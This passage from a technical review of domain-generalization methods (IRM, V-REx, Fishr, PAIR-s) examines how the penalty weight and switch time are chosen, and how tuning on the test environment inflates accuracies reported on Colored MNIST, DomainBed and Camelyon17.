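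Zaveri developed the rule on two image datasets, then fixed it before testing it on two others that had 14 test environments in total. Accuracy was 0.097 points higher than with pooled validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better in five environments and worse in nine. Zaveri tuned settings such as the learning rate and weight decay without an invariance penalty, so his experiments do not test the choice of a switch time.

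The rule would not have solved Colored MNIST. If the accuracies in the table are used as the left-out scores, the mean minus the standard deviation is 80 for colour and 75 for shape, so the rule would choose colour. Shape would score higher only if the standard deviation had a weight of more than 2. The shortlist could also remove every shape-only model before this comparison, because these models have lower pooled accuracy than the colour-only models.

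### Matching accuracy across environments

A different rule, based on the gap column in the table, is to keep only the models whose accuracy is about the same in every training environment and select the most accurate of those. This excludes the colour-only model, whose accuracies differ by 10 points. The constant and shape-only models remain, and the rule selects the shape-only model because its accuracy is higher, at 75%. In this idealised case, the rule finds the successful switch without any test data.

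Both steps are necessary because a constant model has the same risk on any sample, so selecting only for the smallest difference in risk would always choose a model that has learned nothing.

The comparison has to use held-out data. A colour-based network that has memorised its training images has nearly equal risks on them, but on new images it still scores about 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) objects to selecting models by their IRM penalty because training already minimises it. The paper notes that a higher λ often lowers the penalty without improving accuracy in new environments. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments on Colored MNIST, for example, Bayesian IRM and their extrapolated versions of it reached similar IRMv1 penalties in training but performed differently at test. Held-out data remove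 the part of this problem that comes from memorisation.

Sampling error means that the rule needs a tolerance. DomainBed, for example, holds out a fifth of each environment, which would leave 5,000 images per environment here. For the shape-only model, the standard error of the gap is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{5{,}000}}\approx 0.0087$$

The gap between the shape-only model's two measured accuracies has a standard error of 0.87 percentage points. The two accuracies would be equal only about 1% of the time, so a rule requiring equality would reject almost every good model. With a tolerance of 1.7 points, the shape-only model passes 95% of the time. The colour-only model has almost no chance of passing, because its gap is 10 points with a standard error of 0.71.

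Networks that use both features are harder to exclude. Suppose a network follows colour on a random fraction $f$ of images and shape on the rest. In percentage points, its gap is 10$f$, its average training-environment accuracy is 75 + 10$f$ and its test accuracy is 75 − 65$f$. Each extra point of gap therefore comes with one more point of validation accuracy and 6.5 fewer points of test accuracy. Because the rule selects the most accurate model within the tolerance, it tends to select one that uses as much colour as the tolerance allows. With a tolerance of 1.7 points, that model would score 64% at test, compared with 75% for a network that uses only shape. Ten times as many held-out images would allow a tolerance of about 0.5 points and reduce the loss to between three and four points.

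Reversing the two steps, by first discarding models with an accuracy close to 50% and then selecting the smallest gap, could avoid favouring models that still use some colour. But the accuracy cut-off is then hard to choose, because a low one admits models that have barely learned anything and a high one excludes models that use only shape.

Either version assumes that the spurious feature's reliability differs between the training environments and that the invariant feature's reliability does not. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, the rule would select the colour-only model. If the label noise were 20% in one environment and 30% in the other, the shape-only model would score 80% and 70%, and the rule would reject it.

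### A non-invariant model with zero penalty

Selecting the model with the lowest loss among those with almost no IRMv1 penalty on held-out data can fail even with unlimited data, as the counterexample from Kamath and colleagues shows. This rule may seem safer than comparing risks across environments, because differences in label noise cause different risks even in a good model.

In their simplified Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and colour does so with a probability β that varies. As in the two-feature problem of Zhang and colleagues, $u$ is the model's output when shape and colour are both 1, and $v$ its output when shape is 1 and colour is −1. With squared-error loss, the IRMv1 penalty in an environment is zero when:

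$$(1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta)\,u^2+(\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta)\,v^2=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u+(\beta-\alpha)\,v$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves two possibilities:

$$u=v\qquad\text{or}\qquad u+v=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}$$

If $u$ = $v$, the model ignores colour, and the only solutions are the constant model and the invariant one. Solutions with $u$ ≠ $v$ use colour. When α = 0.1, these have $u$ + $v$ = 1.25, and they are $u$ = 0.956 with $v$ = 0.294, and the same values swapped.

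These solutions do not depend on β. A model with $u$ = 0.956 and $v$ = 0.294 has zero penalty however often colour agrees with the label, even in the test environment, so adding training environments of this kind would not expose it. Solutions that use colour exist only when α is below about 14.6%, so the standard test, with 25% label noise, does not have this problem.

Kamath and colleagues give the losses when colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% at test:

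| Model | $u$ | $v$ | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero penalty, uses colour | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule keeps the last three models, whose penalties are zero, and selects the one with the lowest training loss. That model uses colour and has the highest test loss of any except the constant model.

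Checking whether accuracies match across environments would not distinguish these models. All except the constant model use shape to determine the sign of their output, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test environment. Colour affects only their confidence. In real networks the harm can extend to accuracy. On the image version of this task, IRMv1 scored about ten points below the network trained without colour.

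In principle, matching risks separates the invariant model from the zero-penalty model that uses colour. Without rounding, the colour model's risks differ by 0.0165 between the training environments, while the invariant model's are equal. But with 5,000 held-out examples per environment, the standard error of the invariant model's risk gap is 0.0096. A tolerance that accepts the invariant model 95% of the time, about 0.019, also accepts the colour model about 63% of the time. When the colour model is accepted, the rule will usually select it because its loss is lower. The matched-risk rule can therefore fail in practice on the same example, although enough data would prevent this.

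### Combining accuracy and penalties in PAIR-s

Chen and colleagues turned the idea of weighing loss against invariance into a selection method, PAIR-s. It scores a model by a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and its invariance penalties:

$$s=\sum_i \hat p_i\,L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is one of the losses or penalties and $\hat p_i$ its share of the total weight. The weights do not depend on the λ used in training, so the score can compare runs with different values of λ. Chen and colleagues estimate the typical ratio between the penalties and the ordinary loss from earlier runs and make the weight on the penalties 100 times larger. Selection then has four steps:

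1. Discard the early checkpoints from each run, in case the network has not yet converged.
2. Keep the checkpoint with the best score from each run.
3. Discard runs whose validation accuracy falls below a cut-off.
4. Select the remaining run with the best score.

The pseudocode selects the highest score, but the score is a weighted sum of losses, so lower is better and the formula presumably needs the opposite sign.

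PAIR-s assumes that low penalties indicate good performance in new environments. Chen and colleagues say the training methods make the same assumption. The selection step therefore has the same weaknesses, including the counterexample above if the score uses only the IRMv1 penalty. Adding the V-REx penalty would help in that case, because the risks of the model that uses colour differ between environments.

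Chen and colleagues tested PAIR-s with DomainBed's search procedure. On Colored MNIST with the usual two training environments, PAIR-s raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.4% when the test environment was instead the one where colour is right 90% of the time, and from 72.6% to 64.8% when it was the one where colour is right 80% of the time. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, IRMv1's accuracy at its worst location rose from 35.6% to 37.0%.

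The improvement to 24.2% shows that the score contains information that validation accuracy lacks, but 24.2% is still worse than guessing. One possible reason is that a random search may not produce a good run for any rule to select. Another is the accuracy cut-off, which Chen and colleagues set a chosen fraction $p$ of the way from the lowest validation accuracy to the highest.

Whether the best run passes the cut-off can depend on whether other runs failed completely. If the runs include a constant model at 50% accuracy and a colour-only model at 85%, the cut-off is 50 + 35$p$, and a shape-only model at 75% passes if $p$ is below about 0.71. If no run has failed and the shape-only model has the lowest accuracy, the cut-off is 75 + 10$p$, and any positive $p$ excludes that model.

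Noise in the penalties is another limitation. Chen and colleagues estimate the losses from small batches and suggest spending more time on evaluation. The IRMv1 penalty is especially sensitive because small batches inflate it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* uses a correction during training that could also work here. It splits each environment's examples in half and multiplies the two halves' gradients. If the halves are independent, the average of this product is the true squared gradient.

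### Raising λ when overfitting starts

All the rules so far compare finished runs, so they require a search over switch times. Krueger and colleagues suggest watching for overfitting during a single run instead. Their suggestion amounts to this procedure:

1. Hold out part of the data from the training environments.
2. Train with ERM and record the accuracy on the training data and the held-out data.
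3. Raise λ when the gap between the two accuracies starts to grow.
4. Continue training with the penalty.

On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was highest when the penalty rose at about the point where this gap began to increase. The increase clearly came from memorisation, because colour and shape together cannot predict more than 85% of the labels. Real datasets have no such known ceiling, but a growing gap is still a common sign of memorisation.

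The procedure is appealing because it needs no test data and no search over switch times. It also avoids the main fault of validation accuracy, because it uses held-out data only to time the jump, not to judge the resulting model. However, λ must still be chosen separately, and the procedure does not check whether the jump worked.

It can be hard to tell when the gap starts to grow. With 40,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.4 points. In the original settings, the ERM network ended with a training accuracy of 87.4%, so the gap may have grown by only a few points over the whole run. A practical version would need a threshold, perhaps a gap of one point that persists for several epochs. With saved checkpoints, one could return to a network from before the gap appeared.

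No one seems to have published a test of this cue beyond the Colored MNIST runs that suggested it, although Krueger and colleagues warned that it needed one. The Colored MNIST evidence is itself unsettled, because Koyama and Yamaguchi found a later range of usable switch times. If the gap begins to grow at about the same time in both sets of runs, the cue cannot pick a usable switch time for both.

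The procedure assumes that the network learns the invariant feature before it starts to memorise images. This may be false if the network is large, the dataset is small or the invariant feature is hard to learn. On Extended Colored MNIST, no switch time worked well with the original code, so a better cue would not have helped. In single-pass training, the gap may never grow, and λ would then stay low until the end.

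### Setting λ from the number of environments

A formula for λ would at least reduce the search to the switch time. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, propose a close relative of V-REx that penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance. Its loss is the average risk plus λ times the standard deviation, and they set the weight with:

$$\lambda=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt n}$$

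Here $n$ is the number of training environments and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. If the training environments are a random sample and $n is large enough, the loss of a given model is, with probability $1-\gamma$, an upper bound on its average risk over all environments. With three training environments and the 97.5% quantile, 1.96, $\lambda$ is about 1.13.

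Colored MNIST has two training environments, so the same quantile gives λ = 1.39. At this weight, the best colour-only model has a loss of 0.53, against 0.56 for the shape-only model, so the formula leads to the wrong feature. The shape-only model has the lower loss only when λ exceeds 2, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.8%.

Even then, a network that can combine the features can lower its loss by using a little colour. Adding a small colour logit $c$ to the shape-only model lowers the average risk by 0.2625$c$ and raises the standard deviation by 0.0375$c$. Using colour therefore lowers the loss unless λ exceeds 7. A λ that large would require a quantile of 9.9 in the formula, far beyond any ordinary confidence level.

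The mismatch arises because the formula protects against a high average risk over environments like those in training, and the Colored MNIST test environment is not typical of them. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in training, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 10% of the time at test. The normal approximation is also doubtful with two or three environments.

Xie and colleagues tested the weight of 1.13 on PACS and measured the worst accuracy across its four environments. It was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with ERM, depending on which environment they left out of training, but most of these gains were smaller than the spread between runs. Weights of 1 and 10 did about as well. For Colored MNIST, they reported the best test accuracy reached during 500 epochs instead of relying on the formula, because the results depended heavily on λ and the other settings.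 The formula also doesn't determine the switch time.

### Tuning on a separate development task

Another approach is to tune the schedule on a different task whose test environment is available, then use the same settings on the task of interest. This allows a direct search for settings that give good test accuracy, without using test data from the task of interest. It assumes that the same settings suit both tasks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related.

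In their robotics experiments, Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty weight and switch time on the cart-and-pole task, then applied them to two other simulated tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. Over ten runs on each task, REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. This is direct evidence that a switch time can carry over to a new task when the simulator, the training algorithm and the type of spurious feature stay the same. The experiments do not show that the chosen time was the best for the new tasks, because Krueger and colleagues did not vary it there.

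They also used VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, as a development task for PACS. They searched over batch size, learning rate and penalty weight, chose the settings with the best test performance on VLCS, and applied them unchanged to PACS. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | VLCS, used for tuning | PACS, same settings |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.56 | 70.60 |
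| IRM | 72.54 | 70.91 |
| V-REx | 73.30 | 71.07 |

V-REx's lead over ERM shrank from 1.7 points on VLCS to 0.5 on PACS. Some decline is normal, because the VLCS scores benefit from tuning on the test environment. The VLCS environments also differ in the source of the photographs, while the PACS environments differ in artistic style. The search did not include a switch time, so the result shows only that a penalty weight, here 0.1, can transfer without doing harm.

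A development task built from the real data might transfer better. For example, one could add a coloured border to the training images, make it agree with the label at a different rate in each environment, and reverse the relation in a held-out copy. The network, batch size and number of images would match the real task. But the best switch time would still depend on how quickly the network learns the border, and the real spurious feature may take much longer to learn.

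## What tuning on the test environment does to the results

Many of the best-known accuracies for IRM and V-REx on Colored MNIST come from settings that researchers chose using the test environment. Researchers can tell from the test data whether a trained network uses shape or colour, and selecting on this can raise the reported accuracy by tens of percentage points. Picking the best score also favours lucky runs, but this adds a few points at most if each score is an average over many runs.

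### What the researchers say they did

Researchers have been fairly open about tuning on the test environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues strike through the results they obtained this way, including their accuracies on VLCS. They call it "inappropriate to assume access to the test environment" when the goal is to generalise to unknown distributions.

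They also point out a less obvious leak. On PACS, each of the four environments serves in turn as the test environment while the model trains on the other three, so anyone who has examined results on any of the four has already used test data for one of the rounds. Colored MNIST has a similar problem, because everyone who works on it knows that the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. A researcher who raises λ to 10,000 because smaller values leave the network relying on colour is using that knowledge, even without a formal search.

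Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight and stopping point by what they call "directly peeking at the OoD test performance" (OoD means out-of-distribution). When they also chose the pretraining length this way, they had 625 combinations of settings for each of IRMv1 and V-REx. They say the small size of Colored MNIST makes peeking hard to avoid. The number of environments seems a bigger obstacle than the number of images, because two are used for training and one for testing, which leaves none for validation.

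*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in every environment, including the test environment. The paper admits that this is "not good practice" but found no principled rule that used only the training environments. Training was unstable, so a run could reach a good accuracy and then lose it, and stopping this way records the good accuracy. The paper suggests keeping a separate environment for validation, which would require at least four environments: two for training, one for validation and one for testing.

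### How the switch at step 190 spread

Researchers who do no tuning of their own can also end up using a setting tuned on the test environment, by copying it from an earlier paper. Krueger and colleagues kept IRM's settings and replaced only the penalty. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, also replaced only the penalty, using one on differences in gradient variance between environments. They kept the network, the learning rate, the λ of about 91,257 and the switch at epoch 190.

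They say in one place that these settings came from a grid search and in another that they came from a random search over 50 trials, but don't say how they chose the best settings. The search is very unlikely to have used validation on the training environments, because that would have favoured a network that relies on colour.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the accuracy of the same networks on grayscale test images.

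| Method | Training | Test | Grayscale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.7 |
| IRM | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| V-REx | 71.7 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.5 | 68.6 ± 2.2 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 70.2 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0 ± 0.9 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 70.2 ± 1.1 |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 0.9 |

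This comparison between penalties is well controlled. V-REx and Fishr had no search of their own and used the settings tuned for IRM, so extra tuning cannot explain their lead over it. If anything, those settings put them at a disadvantage.

The settings still contain information from the test environment. The choice of 91,257 for λ is based on knowing that the penalty should override the fit to the training data, and the switch at epoch 190 is based on knowing when this network has learned shape but has not yet memorised too many images. Both settings depend on the data and the network as well as on the penalty, so V-REx and Fishr can benefit from them too.

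ERM benefits much less from this tuning, because it has no penalty weight or switch time to tune. When Zhang and colleagues also tuned ERM, trying five strengths of L2 regularisation, its test accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 17.1% and 14.0% in the papers that reused IRM's settings. IRMv1's lead over ERM was then about 42 points instead of about 50, so unequal tuning explains only a small part of the lead.

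The last row of the table shows another problem with judging by test accuracy. Training only the feature extractor with Fishr gave the highest test accuracy, but it was eight points above the training accuracy and almost four above the accuracy on grayscale images. A network would show this pattern if it had learned to lean slightly against colour. Suppose a network predicts the opposite of what colour indicates on a random fraction $f$ of images and follows shape on the rest. With perfect digit recognition, its accuracies in per cent are:

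$$\text{training: } 75-60f\qquad\qquad\text{test: } 75+15f$$

At $f$ = 1, the network ignores shape and scores 15% in training and 90% at test. Validating on the test environment would therefore select a network that reverses colour over one that ignores it. Krueger and colleagues guarded against this in one of their searches by counting a run as successful only if its training accuracy was higher than its test accuracy. The first and last of the three Fishr variants would fail that check, the first by less than two points.

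Ramé and colleagues also applied the same settings to Colored MNIST without the 25% label noise, for which nobody had tuned them. Test accuracy was 91.8% for ERM, 82.2% for IRM and 95.3% for V-REx. Without the noise, shape predicts the label perfectly, so ERM gains much less from using colour. They attribute IRM's poor result to a known weakness when the invariant feature is fully predictive. They did not try other switch times, so the reused schedule could also be partly responsible.

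### DomainBed scores by selection procedure

DomainBed shows most clearly how test data affect the results, because it applies different selection procedures to the same search. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST in per cent, with standard errors over three repetitions of the whole search. The V-REx score in the first row comes from Krueger and colleagues, who compared it with the published scores for ERM and IRM.

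| Selection procedure | Source | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.1 |
| Training-environment validation | Ramé and colleagues | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 0.4 | not included |
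| Test-environment validation | *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 0.2 | not included |
| Test-environment validation | Ramé and colleagues | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |

V-REx scores 52.1% in one paper and 67.0% in another mainly because the selection procedures differ, so the gap is not good evidence of a better implementation. Ramé and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from a later version of the DomainBed paper, which explains the smaller differences between rows that use the same procedure.

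All these figures are averages over three rounds, with a different environment used for testing in each round. Ramé and colleagues also report the accuracy for each round. The column headings show how often colour agrees with the label in the test environment.

| Method and selection | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-environment validation | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
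| V-REx, training-environment validation | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| ERM, test-environment validation | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| V-REx, test-environment validation | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

The 52% average combines two good results with one very bad one, so it doesn't mean the model is guessing. When the test environment is one of the first two, the training data include the environment where colour usually predicts the wrong label. Colour is then right at most half the time on average across the training data, so even ERM learns shape. Only the 10% column tests whether the penalty can remove a spurious feature that is useful throughout training.

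In that column, V-REx leads ERM by 26.5 points with test-environment validation and by 0.2 without it, so nearly all of the measured advantage comes from tuning on the test environment. This tuning also raises ERM's score by almost 19 points, presumably because some learning rates and batch sizes make the network rely less on colour. Comparing test-tuned V-REx with ERM chosen on training environments would show a lead of 45 points, but 19 of those would come from tuning only V-REx on the test environment.

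V-REx's 55.2% has a standard error of 4.0 and is still well below its score in the original test. The two tests differ in much more than the switch time. DomainBed uses a convolutional network, 5,000 steps and random batch sizes between 8 and 512. Its oracle selection can choose only among the final networks from 20 random settings.

Leave-one-environment-out selection gives the lowest scores, possibly because a network trained on one environment and scored on another where the link between colour and label reverses does best if it has learned almost nothing. The procedure could then favour settings that learn poorly.

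Even the result of testing the delayed penalty depends on the selection procedure. Ramé and colleagues tried Fishr with and without an initial ERM phase, which they call a warm-up, and with and without a moving average that smooths the noisy estimates from small batches. The table gives accuracy when colour predicts the label correctly for 10% of test examples.

| Version of Fishr | Training-environment validation | Test-environment validation |
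|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, no moving average | 9.9 ± 0.0 | 29.5 ± 1.1 |
| Warm-up only | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 4.5 |
| Warm-up and moving average | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 58.9 ± 3.7 |

With training-environment validation, none of the changes makes any difference. With test-environment validation, the warm-up adds 4.5 points, no more than its standard error, and Ramé and colleagues conclude that it does not seem critical. That may be premature, because they tested the warm-up only without the moving average, when the penalty had little effect. They did not try the moving average without a warm-up, which would have shown how much the warm-up matters once the penalty is effective.

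Search ranges can also carry information from earlier experiments. For Fishr, Ramé and colleagues drew the switch step uniformly from 0 to 5,000, which places 40% of the draws between 10% and 50% of the run, compared with 17.5% for a log-uniform draw from 1 to 10,000. They note that earlier work had not discussed how to choose such ranges. They tried upper limits of 10,000 and 100,000 for λ, and the average over all seven datasets differed by only 0.1 points with test-environment validation and not at all with training-environment validation.

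On the other six datasets, test-environment validation does not favour the invariance penalties. Averaging the scores that Ramé and colleagues list gives:

| Selection procedure | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 69.1 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Test-environment validation | 70.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 |

ERM's lead over both methods is larger when tuning uses test data than when it doesn't. On TerraIncognita, IRM is 1.5 points ahead of ERM with training-environment validation but 2.5 points behind with test-environment validation.

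IRM's average is also lower with oracle selection, which uses test data. This is possible because DomainBed's version of oracle selection can miss a better network from earlier in training, so its score is not a true upper limit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their oracle scores can be either optimistic or pessimistic for this kind of reason.

### How much luck adds

Suppose that 25 settings are equally good and that the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the spread of IRM's runs in the original test. With normally distributed errors, the highest of 25 single runs will be on average 1.97 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or 4.9 points. If each setting's score is the average of ten runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.79 points and the excess to 1.6 points. In general, the expected excess is:

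$$\text{excess}=m_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt r}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, $r$ the number of runs per setting and $m_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal values. The excess grows slowly with the number of settings:

| Settings compared | Excess with single runs | Excess with ten-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 25 | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |
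| 125 | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 625 | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |

These figures are upper estimates for a real search over switch times. Neighbouring stopping points in the same run have similar accuracies, so 625 combinations give far fewer than 625 independent chances of a lucky high score. Many settings are also too much worse than the best to score highest by luck.

An excess of one or two points matters when two methods are close, as in the original table, where V-REx led IRM by only 1.8 points. It matters much less for the difference between 10% and 55% in DomainBed, which is far too large to come from luck among 20 settings with this spread.

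Running the chosen setting again with new random seeds removes this excess. When Ramé and colleagues repeated the original settings, IRM's score fell from 66.9% to 65.6%, which is consistent with this effect. ERM's score also fell, from 17.1% to 14.0%, so some other difference between the experiments must have affected the scores.

Retraining with new seeds does not remove the larger effect of using test data. If a researcher chose a switch time because it produced a shape-based network, it will probably produce one again, but the researcher still needed the test environment to find it.

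DomainBed selects a network using one fifth of the test environment and measures its accuracy on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of that network's accuracy. But the estimate includes any luck in the network's training, so it overstates the accuracy to expect from another run with the same settings.

Counting how many settings work avoids taking a maximum. Krueger and colleagues did this for versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training environments. Under some of the strongest differences, V-REx beat 50% test accuracy in 4.4% of the random settings for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades, while IRM never did. At those rates, a search of 20 random settings would include at least one success for V-REx with a probability of 59% for classes, more than 99% for digits and 33% for shades. The count still needs test data,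 but unlike a table of best scores, it shows how difficult a good setting would be to find.

### A separate hospital for validation

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, has enough environments for the arrangement that the early IRM implementation's author suggested. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies 34,904 images for validation and a fifth 85,054 for testing. Zhang and colleagues compared tuning on the validation hospital with tuning on 33,560 held-out images from the training hospitals. The invariance methods started from a network pretrained with ERM. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

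| Method | Tuned on training hospitals | Tuned on a separate hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 70.2 ± 8.7 |
| IRMv1 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 68.5 ± 6.2 |
| V-REx | 69.1 ± 8.1 | 69.1 ± 13.2 |
| CLOvE | 71.7 ± 10.2 | 69.0 ± 12.1 |

Using the separate hospital made almost no difference to IRMv1 and V-REx, while ERM gained 3.6 points and CLOvE lost 2.7. None of these changes is meaningful, because an average of five such runs has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues also say that the differences between methods are not significant.

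They found that the test accuracy of IRMv1 and V-REx varied chaotically with the penalty weight, which may explain why better validation data did not help. Any procedure will struggle to choose a good setting if the same setting can give very different accuracies in two runs. When they started from a richer set of features, the accuracies varied much less.

This experiment did not use the test hospital for tuning, but we can estimate the effect of doing so. The search for IRMv1 and V-REx covered 40 combinations of eight penalty weights and five pretraining lengths. With a standard deviation of 8 points and five runs each, the best of 40 equally good combinations would appear about 7.7 points better than it is. That is more than any difference in the table, so tuning on the test hospital could easily have given a convincing lead to a method with no advantage on this task.

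### When test-tuned results are useful

Ramé and colleagues defend test-environment validation and use it for their main results. They argue that training-environment validation is biased towards spurious features and low values of λ. They also consider it unrealistic that anyone would deploy a model without first checking it on some labelled examples from the new environment.

The last argument partly holds on Colored MNIST. A user could reject a badly timed switch with just ten labelled test images, because a shape-only network would get more of them right than a colour-only network more than 99.9% of the time. But detecting a two-point difference in accuracy between two switch times would take about 4,400 labelled images if the networks made independent errors.

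However, someone with labelled test images could also train on them, so the fair comparison would be with methods that do, such as ERM followed by a little fine-tuning on those images. Ramé and colleagues evaluate each setting only once, which limits how much information the search can use from the test environment but does not answer this objection.

The better defence of tuning on the test environment is that it shows what a method can achieve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept test-tuned results for this purpose, as a step in developing methods that do not yet have a selection procedure. On Colored MNIST, the test-tuned results establish that V-REx and IRM can produce networks that mostly ignore colour.

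Results tuned on the test environment are even more informative when a method fails. Zhang and colleagues' runs from a random start failed even with settings chosen by test accuracy, so better validation could not have fixed them, at least within the range of settings they tried. The same applies to the other six DomainBed datasets, where IRM and V-REx score below ERM on average even with access to test data.

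### What to report

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend labelling oracle results as such and stating how the experiment limited access to the test environment. For methods with a switch time, a reader would also need to know:

- which data determined the switch time, λ and the stopping point, and where any inherited values came from;
- how many combinations the search covered, over what ranges, and whether ERM had a search of the same size;
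- the accuracy with training-environment validation alongside the oracle accuracy;
- the accuracy in each test environment, since an average can hide a score of 10%;
- the training accuracy of the selected network, which can reveal a model that has learned to reverse the spurious feature;
- the results of new runs with the chosen settings, and how accuracy changes at earlier and later switch times.

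## Methods that reduce or remove the choice

A good switch time is hard to find without test data, so several methods try to make IRM and V-REx less dependent on it. Most of them replace it with another setting, which helps only if that setting is easier to choose. Bayesian IRM and the extrapolated penalties try to make the penalty work better after the switch rather than decide when to switch.

### Batch normalisation without a jump

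Koyama and Yamaguchi found that batch normalisation can make the jump in λ unnecessary on Colored MNIST. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values across a batch to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, then applies a learned scale and shift.

The network had four layers of 2,500 units and trained for 500 iterations. Its lowest accuracy across ten random test environments averaged 59.2%, against 17.2% for ERM. Other groups reached about 67% on the standard test with a well-timed jump in the penalty weight, so avoiding the jump may reduce accuracy somewhat, although the networks and tests differ. On Extended Colored MNIST, IRM with batch normalisation scored 43.0 ± 8.0%, above the 25% that shape alone achieves in the worst environment but far below the 75% possible with shape and blue together.

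This result partly supports the idea that an early penalty stops learning by shrinking the network's outputs. Halving all the weights entering a normalised unit also halves the unit's mean and spread, which leaves the normalised values unchanged, so the network cannot shrink its outputs by shrinking those weights.

Even with batch normalisation, training can shrink the learned scales or the weights of the last layer, so normalisation prevents only some of the ways a network can reach a constant output. With 2,500 inputs, a common initialisation gives the last layer weights of about 0.02. Koyama and Yamaguchi used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0015, which could bring such weights close to zero in a dozen or so updates. Batch normalisation also tends to speed up training, so the network may learn useful features before the penalty can stop it. Recording the size of the outputs during training,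 with and without normalisation, would help to separate these explanations.

Without the jump, the user no longer has to decide when to raise λ but still has to decide when to stop training. Koyama and Yamaguchi found that shorter runs generally gave better results when there were few training environments, which they attribute to less overfitting.

### ERM pretraining with a lower learning rate

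A simpler proposal keeps the switch but makes the second phase gentler. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Colored MNIST with ERM for 400 steps before applying each method. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A network trained on grayscale digits scored 72.1%.

| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
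|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 1.5 |
| IRM | 52.5 ± 2.4 | 69.7 ± 0.9 |
| V-REx | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 71.6 ± 0.5 |
| EQRM | 53.4 ± 1.7 | 71.4 ± 0.4 |

They conclude that pretraining "can likely replace" more delicate schedules. They also suggest a lower learning rate afterwards, as does the 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, but they tested neither idea thoroughly.

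Going from no penalty to a large one after 400 steps is still a jump, so this approach simplifies the schedule without removing the choice. The 400 steps also amount to less training than they appear to. At the learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move a parameter by about 0.04 in 400 updates, a little less than in the runs where Krueger and colleagues found the best switch at about epoch 100. The network also used dropout, which switches off random units during training and usually slows memorisation. Someone who copied the 400 steps but not the learning rate or the dropout could easily switch too late.

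A lower learning rate limits how far the network's parameters can move after the switch. If the cosine decay covers the whole 600-step run, the last 200 steps can move a parameter by only about 0.002. This limits memorisation, but it also makes it harder to correct a network that has learned too little about shape. The user has to choose both a pretraining length and a second learning rate. Eastwood and colleagues selected the settings with test-environment validation, as in most work on Colored MNIST, and chose the search ranges based on test performance.

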